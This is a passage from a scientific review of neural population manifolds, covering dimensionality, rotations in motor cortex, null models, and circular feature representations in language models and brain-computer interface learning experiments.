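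Studies with smaller recordings had already found signs of both parts of this result. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimensionality in the taste cortex of rats grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and grew faster between trials than when the rat was tasting something. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that tens of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys were enough to identify the dominant shared patterns. A recording of 100 cells can therefore describe the strongest patterns well and still miss most of the dimensions.

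### How much intrinsic dimension explains

Stringer's and Manley's groups measured embedding dimension by counting flat directions. Given De and Chaudhuri's results, a few underlying variables could therefore produce the high counts.

Researchers can measure intrinsic dimension by counting how many data points lie within a small distance of a given point and seeing how the count grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^D on a manifold of intrinsic dimension *D*. But when *D* is large, hardly any points are close enough to count.

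Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues developed a method for estimating intrinsic dimension that needs far fewer points, because it assumes that the data in each neighbourhood spread out evenly in all directions (*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, 2026). They applied it to recordings from one of Stringer's mice. About 1,200 principal components explained 95% of the variance in responses to the 2,800 natural images, and the participation ratio was about 140. The estimated intrinsic dimension was 215 in one recording and 189 in another, with wide ranges of about 110 to 245. The researchers found no significant curvature and concluded that the responses form a roughly flat manifold of about 150 dimensions.

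The distinction between intrinsic and embedding dimension thus explains part of the conflict. Many of the 1,200 components carried very little variance, but an intrinsic dimension near 200 is still high. This is expected because natural images differ in many ways, and a mouse would see poorly if its visual cortex reduced them to three variables. Low-dimensional manifolds are more plausible for low-dimensional variables, such as head direction.

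Even then, experimenters have to sample the variable finely. Fadanni and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 12 for responses to 32 gratings that varied only in angle, which should give a dimension of 1. The narrow ring code with bumps of 0.2 radians shows how this can happen. With 32 evenly spaced angles, the distance from each point to its nearest neighbours is 46% of the distance to the opposite side of the ring, and the distance to its third neighbours is already 94%. With only eight angles, even the nearest neighbours are 99% as far away as the opposite side, so the distances give almost no evidence of a ring.

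Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024), in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, analysed a data set with much finer sampling, in which a microscope recorded up to 50,000 neurons while mice saw images at random rotations. They averaged the responses in bins of about three degrees and applied persistent homology using two measures of distance. With straight-line distances, most of the barcodes had three or more loops and no consistent shape. With geodesic distances, which follow the data from neighbour to neighbour, they found a single circle for nearly every type of image, even though the analysis included cells with no clear tuning. Finding the circle required both many neurons and many angles.

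This circle is one-dimensional and strongly curved. Natural images produced about 200 dimensions in the same area of the cortex, a difference due to the stimuli.

### Curvature outside the visual cortex

In 2023 Cátia Fortunato, Juan Gallego and colleagues compared flat and curved descriptions of activity in the motor cortex of monkeys, mice and people, and in the striatum of mice. They found curved manifolds in all of them. The curvature differed between brain regions and became clearer when the task required more varied activity. In simulated recurrent networks, the degree of curvature depended on how the neurons were connected.

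Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) ran several methods on published data in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* and reached a compatible result. Linear and nonlinear methods often agreed, but the nonlinear ones tended to find fewer dimensions when behaviour was more complex. The flat spaces in the stability studies are therefore best seen as approximations to curved surfaces, and the approximation is better for simple tasks. Simple tasks may also be why activity looked low-dimensional in the first place. That argument needs separate tests, as do the well-known rotations of activity in the motor cortex.

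The large number of dimensions in the million-neuron recordings remains unexplained. These dimensions could come from noise that neurons share, unmeasured variables, or the embedding of a strongly curved manifold. Estimates of intrinsic dimension cannot distinguish these possibilities without far more samples than an experiment can collect.

### Circles and curves in language models

Recording from a language model has none of these sampling limits, because researchers can run any number of inputs without measurement noise. But one activation vector can be a sum of points on many manifolds. Ten circles added in separate planes form a ten-dimensional surface that no realistic number of points could cover. Neuroscientists avoid much of this problem by recording from one nucleus or selecting one module of grid cells. When grid cells also respond to head direction, the torus gains a third circular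 dimension.

In 2024, Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues found the best-known circular representations in language models, in GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. They trained sparse autoencoders, grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Some groups produced circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order. The researchers counted a shape as one feature only if it could not be split into independent features of lower dimension or into features that never occur together. A circle meets the first condition because its two coordinates depend on each other, so when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

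The seven days of the week can occupy only seven main positions, so a variable with many values gives better evidence for a continuous curve. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described such a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continues a text with a fixed line width, it has to track how many characters it has written since the last line break, although its tokens vary in length and it is not given a count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each count up to 150. The averages lay along a single curve winding through about six dimensions, which contained 95% of their variance.

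The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of about 6, as expected from a population of moderately narrow tuning curves. The dictionary features fit this description. Each was active over a limited range of counts, as a place cell is active in one part of a room, and the ranges widened as the count increased. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the bending as a compromise between a straight line, which would use only one dimension but make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would use too many dimensions.

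A researcher who expects a circle may find one where another shape would fit better. To address this, Federico Tiblias, Iryna Gurevych and colleagues compared candidate shapes in 2025. Each shape specifies how far apart the values of a variable should be. January and December are 11 steps apart on a line but neighbours on a circle, and in a set of unordered clusters every pair of months is equally far apart. For each shape, the researchers looked for a linear projection of the activations that reproduced these distances, and scored how well it did.

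Tiblias and colleagues found that the best shape for dates, times and durations differed between variables and included circles, lines and clusters. Comparing candidate shapes makes a claim about one of them more credible, but it can only identify the best of the shapes tested. It also requires labels, so it cannot reveal a variable that nobody has thought of. Chaudhuri and colleagues' analysis of the head-direction ring needed no labels.

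Work from 2026 has begun to remove the need for labels in language models too. Bhalla and colleagues regrouped dictionary directions and found a manifold for scientific uncertainty that they had not been looking for. The method cannot identify every manifold, because it can only use what the autoencoder has captured.

### Stability across training runs and models

The comparison between animals is cleaner in artificial networks, because researchers can train the same network repeatedly from different random weights. Fadanni and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks with 256 units on each of 20 simple tasks modelled on monkey experiments. In the tasks that required a response towards or away from a single stimulus, the intrinsic dimension was between 2.2 and 2.6. This is close to two, the number of variables that describe the activity (the angle of the response and the time within the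 trial). The number of significant principal components varied from 3 to 11, depending on both the task and the training run. Intrinsic dimension was thus more reproducible, and manifolds with about the same intrinsic dimension curved through different numbers of dimensions.

Tiblias and colleagues found that the preferred shapes were stable across language model families and sizes. In their comparison of dictionaries, Bhalla and colleagues varied the autoencoder and kept the language model the same, so their results concern a different kind of stability.

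These agreements are looser than the one between monkeys, where Safaie and colleagues matched trajectories moment by moment and transferred a working decoder from one animal to another. Two language models could both place the months on a circle and still differ in the circle's size, the spacing of the months and the number of dimensions the circle bends through.

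## Null models and simulations that test whether a manifold is an artefact

A shape found in high-dimensional data may come from the method of analysis or from some simpler property of the data. Researchers check for this with null models, surrogate data that keep the simpler properties but lack the claimed structure. Choosing a null model was fairly easy for grid cells. When Gardner and colleagues shifted the cells' spike times, the long bars that indicated a torus disappeared. The choice has been much harder for the motor cortex, where researchers have argued since 2012 about whether population activity rotates and what a rotation would mean.

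### The claim that motor cortex rotates

In 2012 Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, proposed that the long argument over which variable motor cortex cells are tuned to rested on a mistake. They treated the motor cortex as a dynamical system, in which the present state of the population largely determines how the state will change next:

d**r**/dt = *f*(**r**) + **u**,

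where **r** is the list of firing rates and **u** is outside input. On this view, preparing a reach puts the population into a starting state, and the activity that drives the muscles follows from it, much as a pendulum's swing follows from where someone lets it go. The tuning of single cells would be incidental.

Nervous systems that produce rhythmic movements, such as a leech's swimming, have population states that go round and round. A reach is not rhythmic, so a rotation during reaching would be more surprising. Churchland and colleagues looked for one in nine data sets from four monkeys, each with 27 to 108 kinds of reach, using a new method called jPCA:

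1. Average each neuron's response over many trials of the same reach. Then subtract the neuron's mean response across all reaches at each moment, which leaves only the differences between reaches.
2. Use PCA to reduce 200 milliseconds of activity to six components.
3. Calculate how the state changes from one 10-millisecond step to the next, and find the skew-symmetric matrix *M* that best predicts this change from the state itself.
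4. Plot the activity in the plane where *M* gives the fastest rotation.

In a skew-symmetric matrix, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the negative of the entry in row *j* and column *i*. In two dimensions this gives

d*x*/d*t* = −ω*y* and d*y*/d*t* = ω*x*,

so the state always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the origin, and circles at ω radians a second. One monkey's activity had an ω of 12 to 13.5, enough to turn the state by 140 to 155 degrees in 200 milliseconds.

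A skew-symmetric matrix can describe only rotations, so step 3 always finds a rotation. Churchland and colleagues therefore also fitted an unrestricted matrix, which can describe growth and decay too, and found that it predicted the changes only slightly better. The plane of rotation contained 28% of the variance on average. The state turned the same way for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions and reaches that curved clockwise or anticlockwise.

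The same analysis found no consistent rotation in simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, in simulated neurons tuned to a mixture of position, velocity and acceleration, or in recordings from the monkeys' muscles. Yet a sum of two rotations at fixed frequencies, with a different size and starting point for each reach, reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle almost perfectly. That model predicts that faster reaches will have larger rotations, not quicker ones, and the neural data matched this prediction.

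### Sequences and travelling waves

Two sinusoidal responses a quarter of a cycle apart trace a circle when plotted against each other, so a rotation may mean only that some neurons peak before others. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, argued that the motor cortex result shows little more than this. They sorted 218 neurons from the 2012 data by when they peaked and found that the order was roughly the same for every reach.

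Lebedev and colleagues then simulated neurons with no motor properties. Each neuron fired in a single bump, slightly later than the one before it, and the height of the bump varied at random between conditions. At first jPCA returned noise. When they delayed the whole sequence by 150 milliseconds in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circles, but not if all the neurons peaked together. They also used linear regression to fit the real recordings to a circle and to a figure of eight. Both fits also worked for reaches that they had left out of the fitting.

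The figure of eight shows how little a plotted shape proves, since nobody thinks the motor cortex computes one. The simulation is less damaging. jPCA failed on the plain sequence because its first step removes whatever all the conditions share, and the sequence was the same in all of them. Lebedev and colleagues call this subtraction arbitrary, but its purpose was to exclude rotations common to every condition. Lebedev and colleagues also had to shift the onset by 150 milliseconds to get the circles back, whereas Churchland and colleagues had aligned their recordings to the start of movement.

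The wave and the rotation are two views of the same pattern. If neuron *i* peaks at phase φᵢ, its response is cos(ω*t* − φᵢ), which is the same as in the ring of cosine-tuned neurons, with time in place of the angle. The activity appears as a wave when the neurons are sorted by φ and as a circle when the population is plotted in its state space. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, found that a travelling wave was a good fit to all five of their data sets, which contained 59 recordings from motor, somatosensory, prefrontal and other areas. They concluded that a wave is sufficient but not necessary for a rotation within one condition.

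The 2012 claim was based on different conditions rotating together, which is a separate matter. Kuzmina and colleagues found that whether they do depends mostly on how variation between conditions compares with variation within them. Some recordings made during grasping fitted a wave but showed no consistent rotation across conditions, so a wave cannot fully explain the shared rotation.

### What the surrogate data keep

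Real motor neurons respond at different delays relative to the movement, but the tuning models of 2012 omitted these delays. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) added them in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*. They simulated 200 velocity-tuned neurons during reaches in 13 directions, with delays that had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. jPCA of the simulated activity produced rotations about as strong as those in real recordings. The original comparison was therefore too weak a test of the dynamical model.

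Michaels and colleagues then designed a null model that could distinguish a tuned population from a dynamical system. For each neuron, they shuffled which response belonged to which reach, while keeping the covariance between neurons about 95% similar to the original. This preserved each neuron's delay, but responses were no longer matched by reach across neurons. Shuffling did not significantly change the strength of rotations in the tuned population (*p* = 0.71), but it weakened them in a simulated dynamical system (*p* < 0.001) and in the recordings from monkeys.

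The separation was narrower for a tuning model that also included position and acceleration (*p* = 0.09), and the test was unreliable with few neurons or few conditions. Lebedev and colleagues object that shuffling may leave data that jPCA cannot handle, but jPCA still found strong rotations in the shuffled tuned population. Shuffling therefore does not generally prevent jPCA from finding rotations.

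In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, who had also worked on the 2012 study, published a more general test. They arranged recordings as a three-way array of neurons, times and conditions. According to Li's *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, they treated three features as primary: the tuning of single neurons, the correlations of firing rates over time, and the correlations between neurons. Each corresponds to the correlations along one side of the array. Elsayed and Cunningham generated surrogate data that kept all three features but were otherwise as random as possible, and used them to test two published claims.

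Activity in the prefrontal cortex has separate readouts of the stimulus and the decision, but the surrogate data had similar readouts, so this structure was an expected by-product of the primary features preserved in the surrogates. Those features did not fully explain the dynamical structure in the motor cortex, because a single linear rule predicted changes in the real activity better than changes in the surrogate activity.

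The result of Elsayed and Cunningham's test depends on which features the surrogates keep. They keep correlations across neurons and across time, but not combinations of the two, such as neuron 5 always peaking 20 milliseconds before neuron 6. A consistent order of that kind could therefore pass the test without any dynamical system behind it. The test is good evidence that the rotations don't come from smooth, correlated noise, but weaker evidence that they don't come from Lebedev's sequences. The shuffles of Michaels and colleagues keep each neuron's delays, so they can test that explanation.

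The test also cannot show whether the recording's dimensionality is meaningful. PCA uses only the covariance between neurons, which every surrogate shares with the real data, so it gives the same number of linear dimensions for both.

Another kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on finding rotations, comes from comparing how simply the data can be described across neurons and across conditions. If neurons are tuned to a few outside signals, every neuron's response is a mixture of the same few patterns. If the population's state follows a fixed linear rule, the conditions differ only in their starting states, so every condition is a mixture of the same few patterns. For a rotation in one plane, two patterns are enough. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* reports that all the data sets from the primary visual cortex were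 simplest across neurons and all those from the primary motor cortex were simplest across conditions. Of the existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones were also simplest across conditions.

The claim that reaches share a common dynamical rule has therefore held up well, but the source of the rule is less certain. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in both the motor and the somatosensory cortex while monkeys corrected their posture after a push on the arm. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, network activity in that study rotated with or without recurrent connections. The rule could come from a feedback loop through the body instead of from the wiring of the motor cortex. Churchland and colleagues had allowed for feedback, but noted that it cannot explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds of activity, before the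 hand has moved.

### Smooth data, simple tasks and analytical choices

Some of the difficulty comes from PCA, which jPCA uses as its second step. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA can return oscillating components from smooth data even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA optimizes a particular statistical property, and the result need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

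As a simple example, suppose the firing rates of a very large population follow independent random walks for a time *T*. The *n*th principal component is then a cosine with *n* half-cycles, cos(*n*π*t*/*T*), and it contains a share 6/(π²*n*²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A plot of the second against the first follows the curve *y* = 2*x*² − 1 (after rescaling), a horseshoe that is easy to mistake for half of a rotation. The waves appear even though no neuron has a rhythm and the neurons are unrelated to each other, because moments close together in time have similar states and waves are the most economical way to describe anything with that property.

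A simple task can also make neural activity look simpler than it is. Peiran Gao, Surya Ganguli and colleagues calculated a limit on the dimension that an experiment can reveal. For example, if a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and activity stays similar for about 150, there are roughly four distinguishable moments. If reach directions cover 360 degrees and activity stays similar over about 90, there are also roughly four distinguishable directions. That gives about 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so averaged activity cannot have a dimension much above 16, even if the experimenter records a million neurons. In recordings from reaching monkeys, the measured dimension was close to such a limit. The low dimension therefore reflected the task and the smoothness of the activity, and is little evidence of what the circuit could do.

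Under the same theory, if the manifold lies at a random angle to the neuron axes, the number of neurons needed to recover its shape grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity. Recording a small number of neurons can therefore give an accurate picture of activity during a simple task, but not of activity that the task doesn't evoke.

In 2020 Mark Humphries distinguished two principles that researchers often conflate. The weak principle is that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of complicated data, and the strong principle is that it reveals how neural circuits compute. Humphries showed that seemingly innocuous choices in the analysis could make either principle appear true.

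Averaging over trials is such a decision. In the ring of 100 cosine-tuned neurons with Poisson noise and a mean of one spike per window, 93 principal components are needed to account for 95% of the variance on single trials. After averaging 100 trials for each angle, two are enough. Whether a researcher reports a high-dimensional population or a flat circle therefore depends on whether they treat the noise as part of the brain's activity or average it away. Humphries looked for evidence that did not come from dimension reduction, found some that supported the strong principle and some that it could not explain, and suggested that the brain uses both principles.

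### Applying the tests to feature manifolds

Researchers who look for manifolds in language models usually vary one concept across a set of prompts, average the activations for each value of the concept, and plot the principal components. If neighbouring values have similar activations, the plot tends to show a smooth curve, for the same reason that the principal components of a random walk form a horseshoe.

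Gurnee and colleagues found a curve in a model's activations for the number of characters in a line. Six dimensions contained 95% of the curve's variance, but the first six components of a long random walk would contain 91%, so the low dimension and the bending are not remarkable by themselves. The order of the points is better evidence that the model tracks the count. If it did not, there would be no reason for counts of 80 and 81 to have similar activations, unless something else in the text, such as the number of tokens since the line break, kept them close. The 95% also applies only to the average activation for each count. As in studies of the brain, averaging removes everything else that varies between one activation and the next.

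The limit set by a simple task is even stricter here, because the averages for seven days of the week can span at most six dimensions in any model. If all seven were equally far apart, and so formed no circle, any two principal components would still explain a third of the variance.

A search that uses labels needs more care. If the average activations for the seven days of the week span six dimensions, linear projections with a constant offset can place them exactly on a circle in calendar order, on a circle in alphabetical order, or on a figure of eight. Testing the projection on new prompts about the same seven days doesn't help, because those activations will land near the old averages. A proper test has to check whether the projection predicts the positions of days left out of the fitting, or compare the fit with fits to shuffled labels under a limit on the projection's freedom.

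Searches without labels are less prone to this problem, but a search through hundreds of candidate planes might find the days of the week in calendar order by luck, because seven points on a circle have only 360 possible orders, ignoring starting point and direction. Twelve months have about 20 million, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the circle of months that Engels, Michaud and colleagues found.

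Elsayed and Cunningham's test does not apply directly to feature manifolds such as the circle of months. The average activation for each month has no time axis, and the covariance across months already determines all the distances between these averages, so surrogates that kept this covariance would contain the same circle as the model. To test a feature manifold, researchers need to choose some other, simpler explanation for those distances as the null model.

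Published work on linear features mostly uses weaker baselines. Lee and colleagues describe studies of three kinds:

- Guo and colleagues (2025) shuffled the pairing between attributes, such as age or occupation, and embeddings. The real pairing gave a better linear fit.
- Reizinger and colleagues (2025) compared linear decoders for image models with chance accuracy.
- Golechha and Nandi (2024) used random concepts to check a claim that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. The random ones were nearly perpendicular too.

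The last result is expected from geometry, because the angle between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is usually within two degrees of a right angle. Lee and colleagues do not describe an untrained-network baseline, although it would separate what a model learned from what comes from its architecture and input. In an untrained language model, "Monday" and "Tuesday" start as unrelated random vectors, so a calendar circle could only come from training. But if the model splits numbers into digits, 41 and 42 share a token and will have similar activations before any training.

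### Circles from the statistics of text

Training can produce a circle without the model doing anything with the cycle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shape to how often words occur near each other. For two words *i* and *j*, the relevant quantity is approximately

log [*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)],

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding them in the same stretch of text, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. The logarithm is zero if the words are independent and positive if they attract each other.

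For months, this quantity depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. It is about the same for January and March as for June and August. In a table of all twelve months, each row is therefore a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always pairs of sine and cosine waves. One pair completes one cycle a year, another completes two, and so on. Simple word embedding models, such as word2vec, learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The slowest pair has the largest, and it arranges the months in a circle.

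The mathematics is nearly the same as for the random walk. In both cases similarity depends only on separation, and the result is a series of waves. When similarity falls off exponentially with separation, as Karkada and colleagues found for months and years, the variance of the *n*th pair of waves is proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²*n*²),

where σ measures how slowly the similarity falls. On a finely divided cycle, the first pair can contain at most about 61% of the variance, which is the share of the first component of the random walk. The remaining waves are the ripples that researchers had noticed in feature manifolds. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. Both predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model.

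The vectors for the months in a word embedding lie on the predicted loop because training itself picks out the largest eigenvectors. The loop is therefore a property of the embedding, unlike the phantom oscillations in brain recordings, which come from the analysis. But the theory explains the loop without assuming that the model uses it to reason about the calendar.

Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle of months depends on co-occurrences between the months. They removed all of these co-occurrences from a table of 25,000 Wikipedia words and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, leaving out "May" because it has other meanings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their co-occurrences with other words also contain information about the seasons. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of such seasonal words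 was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The proof treats the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words at once. The eigenvalues for the season grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while removing the months' co-occurrences with each other changes only 144 entries of the table, so with enough seasonal words the change is too small to disturb the leading waves. The circle is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned any particular fact about months, because it would appear even if the model had never seen two months in one sentence.

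The same theory explains why linear probes, linear readouts trained to predict a variable from a model's activations, can recover the latitude of a city or the year of an event. A linear readout can approximate a straight line by adding up waves of different frequencies. On a cycle, five pairs of waves reproduce the coordinate with a squared error of 11%. A probe can therefore succeed even when the manifold is strongly curved, although researchers have often taken such success to mean that the model stores these quantities along directions.

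For feature manifolds, the geometry predicted from word co-occurrence is a more demanding null model than shuffled labels, because it already includes the circle of months. The interesting structure is whatever a language model adds to that prediction. The effect of context may be an example. Karkada and colleagues found that the representation of the months became more circular from layer to layer when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. Their theory covers only fixed word embeddings, so it cannot explain this effect.

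### What could falsify the linear representation hypothesis

Evidence of this kind can count against the linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis rules something out. The weak version rules out almost nothing, because it covers only "some" features and a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues found 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, and many invoke the hypothesis only to justify linear tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

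One proposal is to replace the broad claim with many smaller ones. Each must specify a model, a location in that model, a feature, a set of inputs, a measure of error and a maximum error. The claim is false if no linear readout at that location recovers the feature for those inputs within the maximum error.

The result of a test can depend on how the variable is labelled and which inputs are used. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, then used linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. The probes were right only 62–75% of the time when pieces were labelled black or white, but 99% of the time when pieces on the same boards were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. The choice of inputs also matters. One set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but less than 30% in a larger one.

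How often words appear together in the training text may explain some of the differences between features. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear relations between countries and their capitals, which often appear together, but not between companies and their chief executives, which do so less often. Lee and colleagues leave open whether co-occurrence is the cause, and whether it is the only one.

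They also separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The claim about formation is that a linear readout can recover the feature from the activations. The claim about use is that the model's later computation relies on that representation to produce its output. The same distinction applies to curved features. "The months lie on a circle in the tenth layer of this model, for these prompts" is a claim about formation, which a null model can test. The claim that the model uses the circle to work out which month comes five months after November is about use, and testing it requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answer.

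## Evidence from interventions on neurons and on manifolds

An experimenter may be able to decode a signal that affects nothing else in the brain. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and the rates change from 20 and 20 spikes a second to 30 and 10. The sum is still 40, so the muscle's response stays the same, although anyone recording both cells can see the change. To find out whether a signal matters, the experimenter has to change it and measure what follows.

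A signal can have no effect on one receiver and a large effect on another, and the motor cortex seems to work this way while a monkey waits to move. When the monkey knows where it will reach but must wait for a go signal, many cells already fire in a way that predicts the direction, distance and speed of the reach. Kalaska (2019), in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, describes a likely reason why the arm stays still. The waiting activity lies in "output-null" directions of the state space, along which activity can change without activating the muscles. After the go signal, it moves into "output-potent" directions, which do activate them. The waiting activity may still have a function, because on the dynamical account of motor cortex it sets the starting point for the movement.

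Fehrman and Meliza (2025) point out in *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* that many of the tools for finding manifolds are correlational. Such tools cannot separate these cases.

### Changing what a monkey's neurons control

A brain-computer interface moves a cursor by applying a rule, called a decoder, to recorded neural activity. Because the experimenter chooses the decoder, they know exactly which cells move the cursor and how, which they never know for arm movements. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) used such an interface to test which new activity patterns a monkey can learn to produce.

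The researchers recorded 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex of two monkeys, which moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. Each unit comprised all the voltage-threshold crossings on one electrode, so it could include spikes from several cells. Every day, the researchers used factor analysis, a relative of PCA, to find ten patterns in which the units varied together. These patterns span a flat ten-dimensional space, which they called the intrinsic manifold. The decoder turned the firing rates into the strengths of the ten patterns, then turned those strengths into horizontal and vertical cursor velocities.

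Sadtler and colleagues then changed one of the two steps. A within-manifold decoder changed how the patterns moved the cursor, while an outside-manifold decoder changed how the units contributed to the patterns. In a simplified case, the firing rates of two units always rise and fall together, and the cursor moves right when their sum rises. If a new decoder moves the cursor left when the sum rises, the monkey can still control the cursor with the old pattern. If the new decoder depends on the difference between the rates, the old pattern doesn't move the cursor, and the monkey has to make one unit fire without the other. The real decoders were less extreme, and the old patterns still moved the cursor under both.

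One monkey did 400 trials with the familiar decoder, 600 with a new one and 200 with the familiar one again. The other did 250, 400 and 200. The researchers scored learning from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a full return to the level reached with the familiar decoder). The monkeys regained good control across 42 within-manifold sessions, but their performance stayed poor across 54 outside-manifold sessions. When the familiar decoder came back after a within-manifold change, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it, similar to the after-effect people experience after adapting to distorting glasses. This did not happen after an outside-manifold change, which suggests that the monkeys had learned little.

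The experiment is strong because Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of decoder closely. Both kinds initially impaired performance equally, lay at similar angles to the familiar decoder, and required similar changes in the preferred directions of single units. If the difficulty of retuning single units limited learning, the two kinds should have been about equally hard to learn. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that the shared patterns may be closer than single neurons to "the elemental units of volitional control".

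The intrinsic manifold in this experiment was a flat space, so the result concerns which units vary together, not curvature. The experiment used ten dimensions partly for convenience. The best-fitting number averaged 9.8 but ranged from 4 to 16 across days.

### New patterns and reversed sequences

In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues showed that this limit is temporary. They gave monkeys several days to learn outside-manifold decoders, increasing the difficulty in steps. The monkeys improved, and their motor cortex produced patterns it had not produced before. The researchers knew the decoder, so they could calculate how each pattern moved the cursor and confirm that the new patterns caused the improvement. An intrinsic manifold measured on one day therefore describes which patterns a population can readily produce over the next few hours, and practice can change it.

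Oby and colleagues used the interface again in 2025 to test the order in which patterns follow one another. They recorded about 90 units in each of three monkeys that moved a cursor back and forth between two targets, A and B. The paths from A to B and from B to A looked much the same in one two-dimensional view of the population's activity, but formed two separate curves in another. The researchers connected the cursor to this second view so that the monkeys could see the curves and had a reason to straighten them, but the curves didn't change. The researchers then asked the monkeys to trace one of the curves backwards and rewarded them for keeping the cursor close to it.

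The monkeys could not do this. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, reports that neither visual feedback nor the reward changed the sequences. Aaron Batista, who led the research with Byron Yu, says in the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) that departing from them was "nearly impossible". The baseline was the monkeys' natural activity with the same interface. Only two dimensions controlled the cursor, so the monkeys were free to do anything in the others. Their activity already passed through every position on the reversed curve, so the obstacle was the order of the states.

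This result is relevant to the dispute over rotations in motor cortex because an order that was easy to reverse would have been hard to attribute to the wiring. But a travelling wave across the neurons could be just as hard to reverse as a rotation, so the experiment does not distinguish between those descriptions. It also does not show that the order is permanent. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, describes the finding as showing that the dynamics "cannot change rapidly".

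### What a limit on learning shows

Sadtler and colleagues concluded that low-dimensional descriptions of activity can reveal "causal constraints". However, they intervened on the decoder, not the brain. The monkeys' failure shows that something prevented them from producing certain patterns within a few hours, but it does not establish what that was or show that any other part of the brain reads the manifold's coordinates.

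The wiring may be unable to produce the patterns. Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, tested this with a recurrent network that controlled a simulated cursor. After changing the decoder, they retrained the network's connections with an ideal error signal, which gave each neuron its exact share of the cursor's error. The network learned both kinds of decoder equally well, and its connections changed by similar amounts. The difference that Sadtler and colleagues found appeared only when Feulner and Clopath made the error signal noisy, sent it to only some neurons, or prevented some connections from changing.

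A brain would have to learn such an error signal. The simulated network could learn it for within-manifold decoders by comparing its own activity with the cursor's movements, and six trials were almost as good as fifty. This method failed for outside-manifold decoders because the activity they depend on hardly varies. If two units rise and fall together, for example, and the cursor depends on the difference between them, watching the cursor gives almost no information about what controls it. Feulner and Clopath had to introduce the new decoder in small steps, as Oby and colleagues had done with the monkeys. On this account, the motor cortex may be able to produce the missing patterns long before the monkey can learn that it needs them.

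Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, attribute the limit on learning to the network's inputs. They kept the recurrent connections fixed and retrained only the connections carrying information about the target and the cursor. After 200 trials, the median recovery was 0.9 for 170 within-manifold decoders and 0.4 for 135 outside-manifold ones. Results also varied among decoders of the same kind, as they had in the monkeys, even when the decoders were equally well aligned with the manifold.

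Gurnani and colleagues explain these differences by controllability, a measure of how easily inputs can push a network's activity in a given direction. Activity usually varies most in the directions that inputs can push it, so a manifold fitted to the activity is a good guide to what the network can learn. When the researchers varied the design of the network's controller to separate controllability from variance, low controllability, not low variance, appeared to limit learning. If that also holds in the brain, the manifold predicts the limit on learning but does not cause it.

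The two models differ on where fast learning happens. Feulner and Clopath found that changes to recurrent connections can leave the manifold intact. In the model of Gurnani and colleagues, such changes reorganized the patterns of shared activity. The monkeys' patterns had stayed stable, so the researchers predict that fast learning depends on changes upstream of the motor cortex. Both models explain the limit at the level of the whole network, without requiring that the brain read the manifold.

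### Stimulating cells on and off an attractor

In 2024 Amit Vinograd, David Anderson and colleagues ran a more direct test by pushing the activity itself, in a group of hypothalamic cells involved in aggression in male mice. When a mouse fights or watches a fight, the joint activity of these cells builds up along one dimension and then fades very slowly. The researchers interpret this dimension as a line attractor, which resembles a ring attractor but has two ends. Their joint activity can stay at nearly any point along the line, and its position may represent how intense and persistent the aggressive state is.

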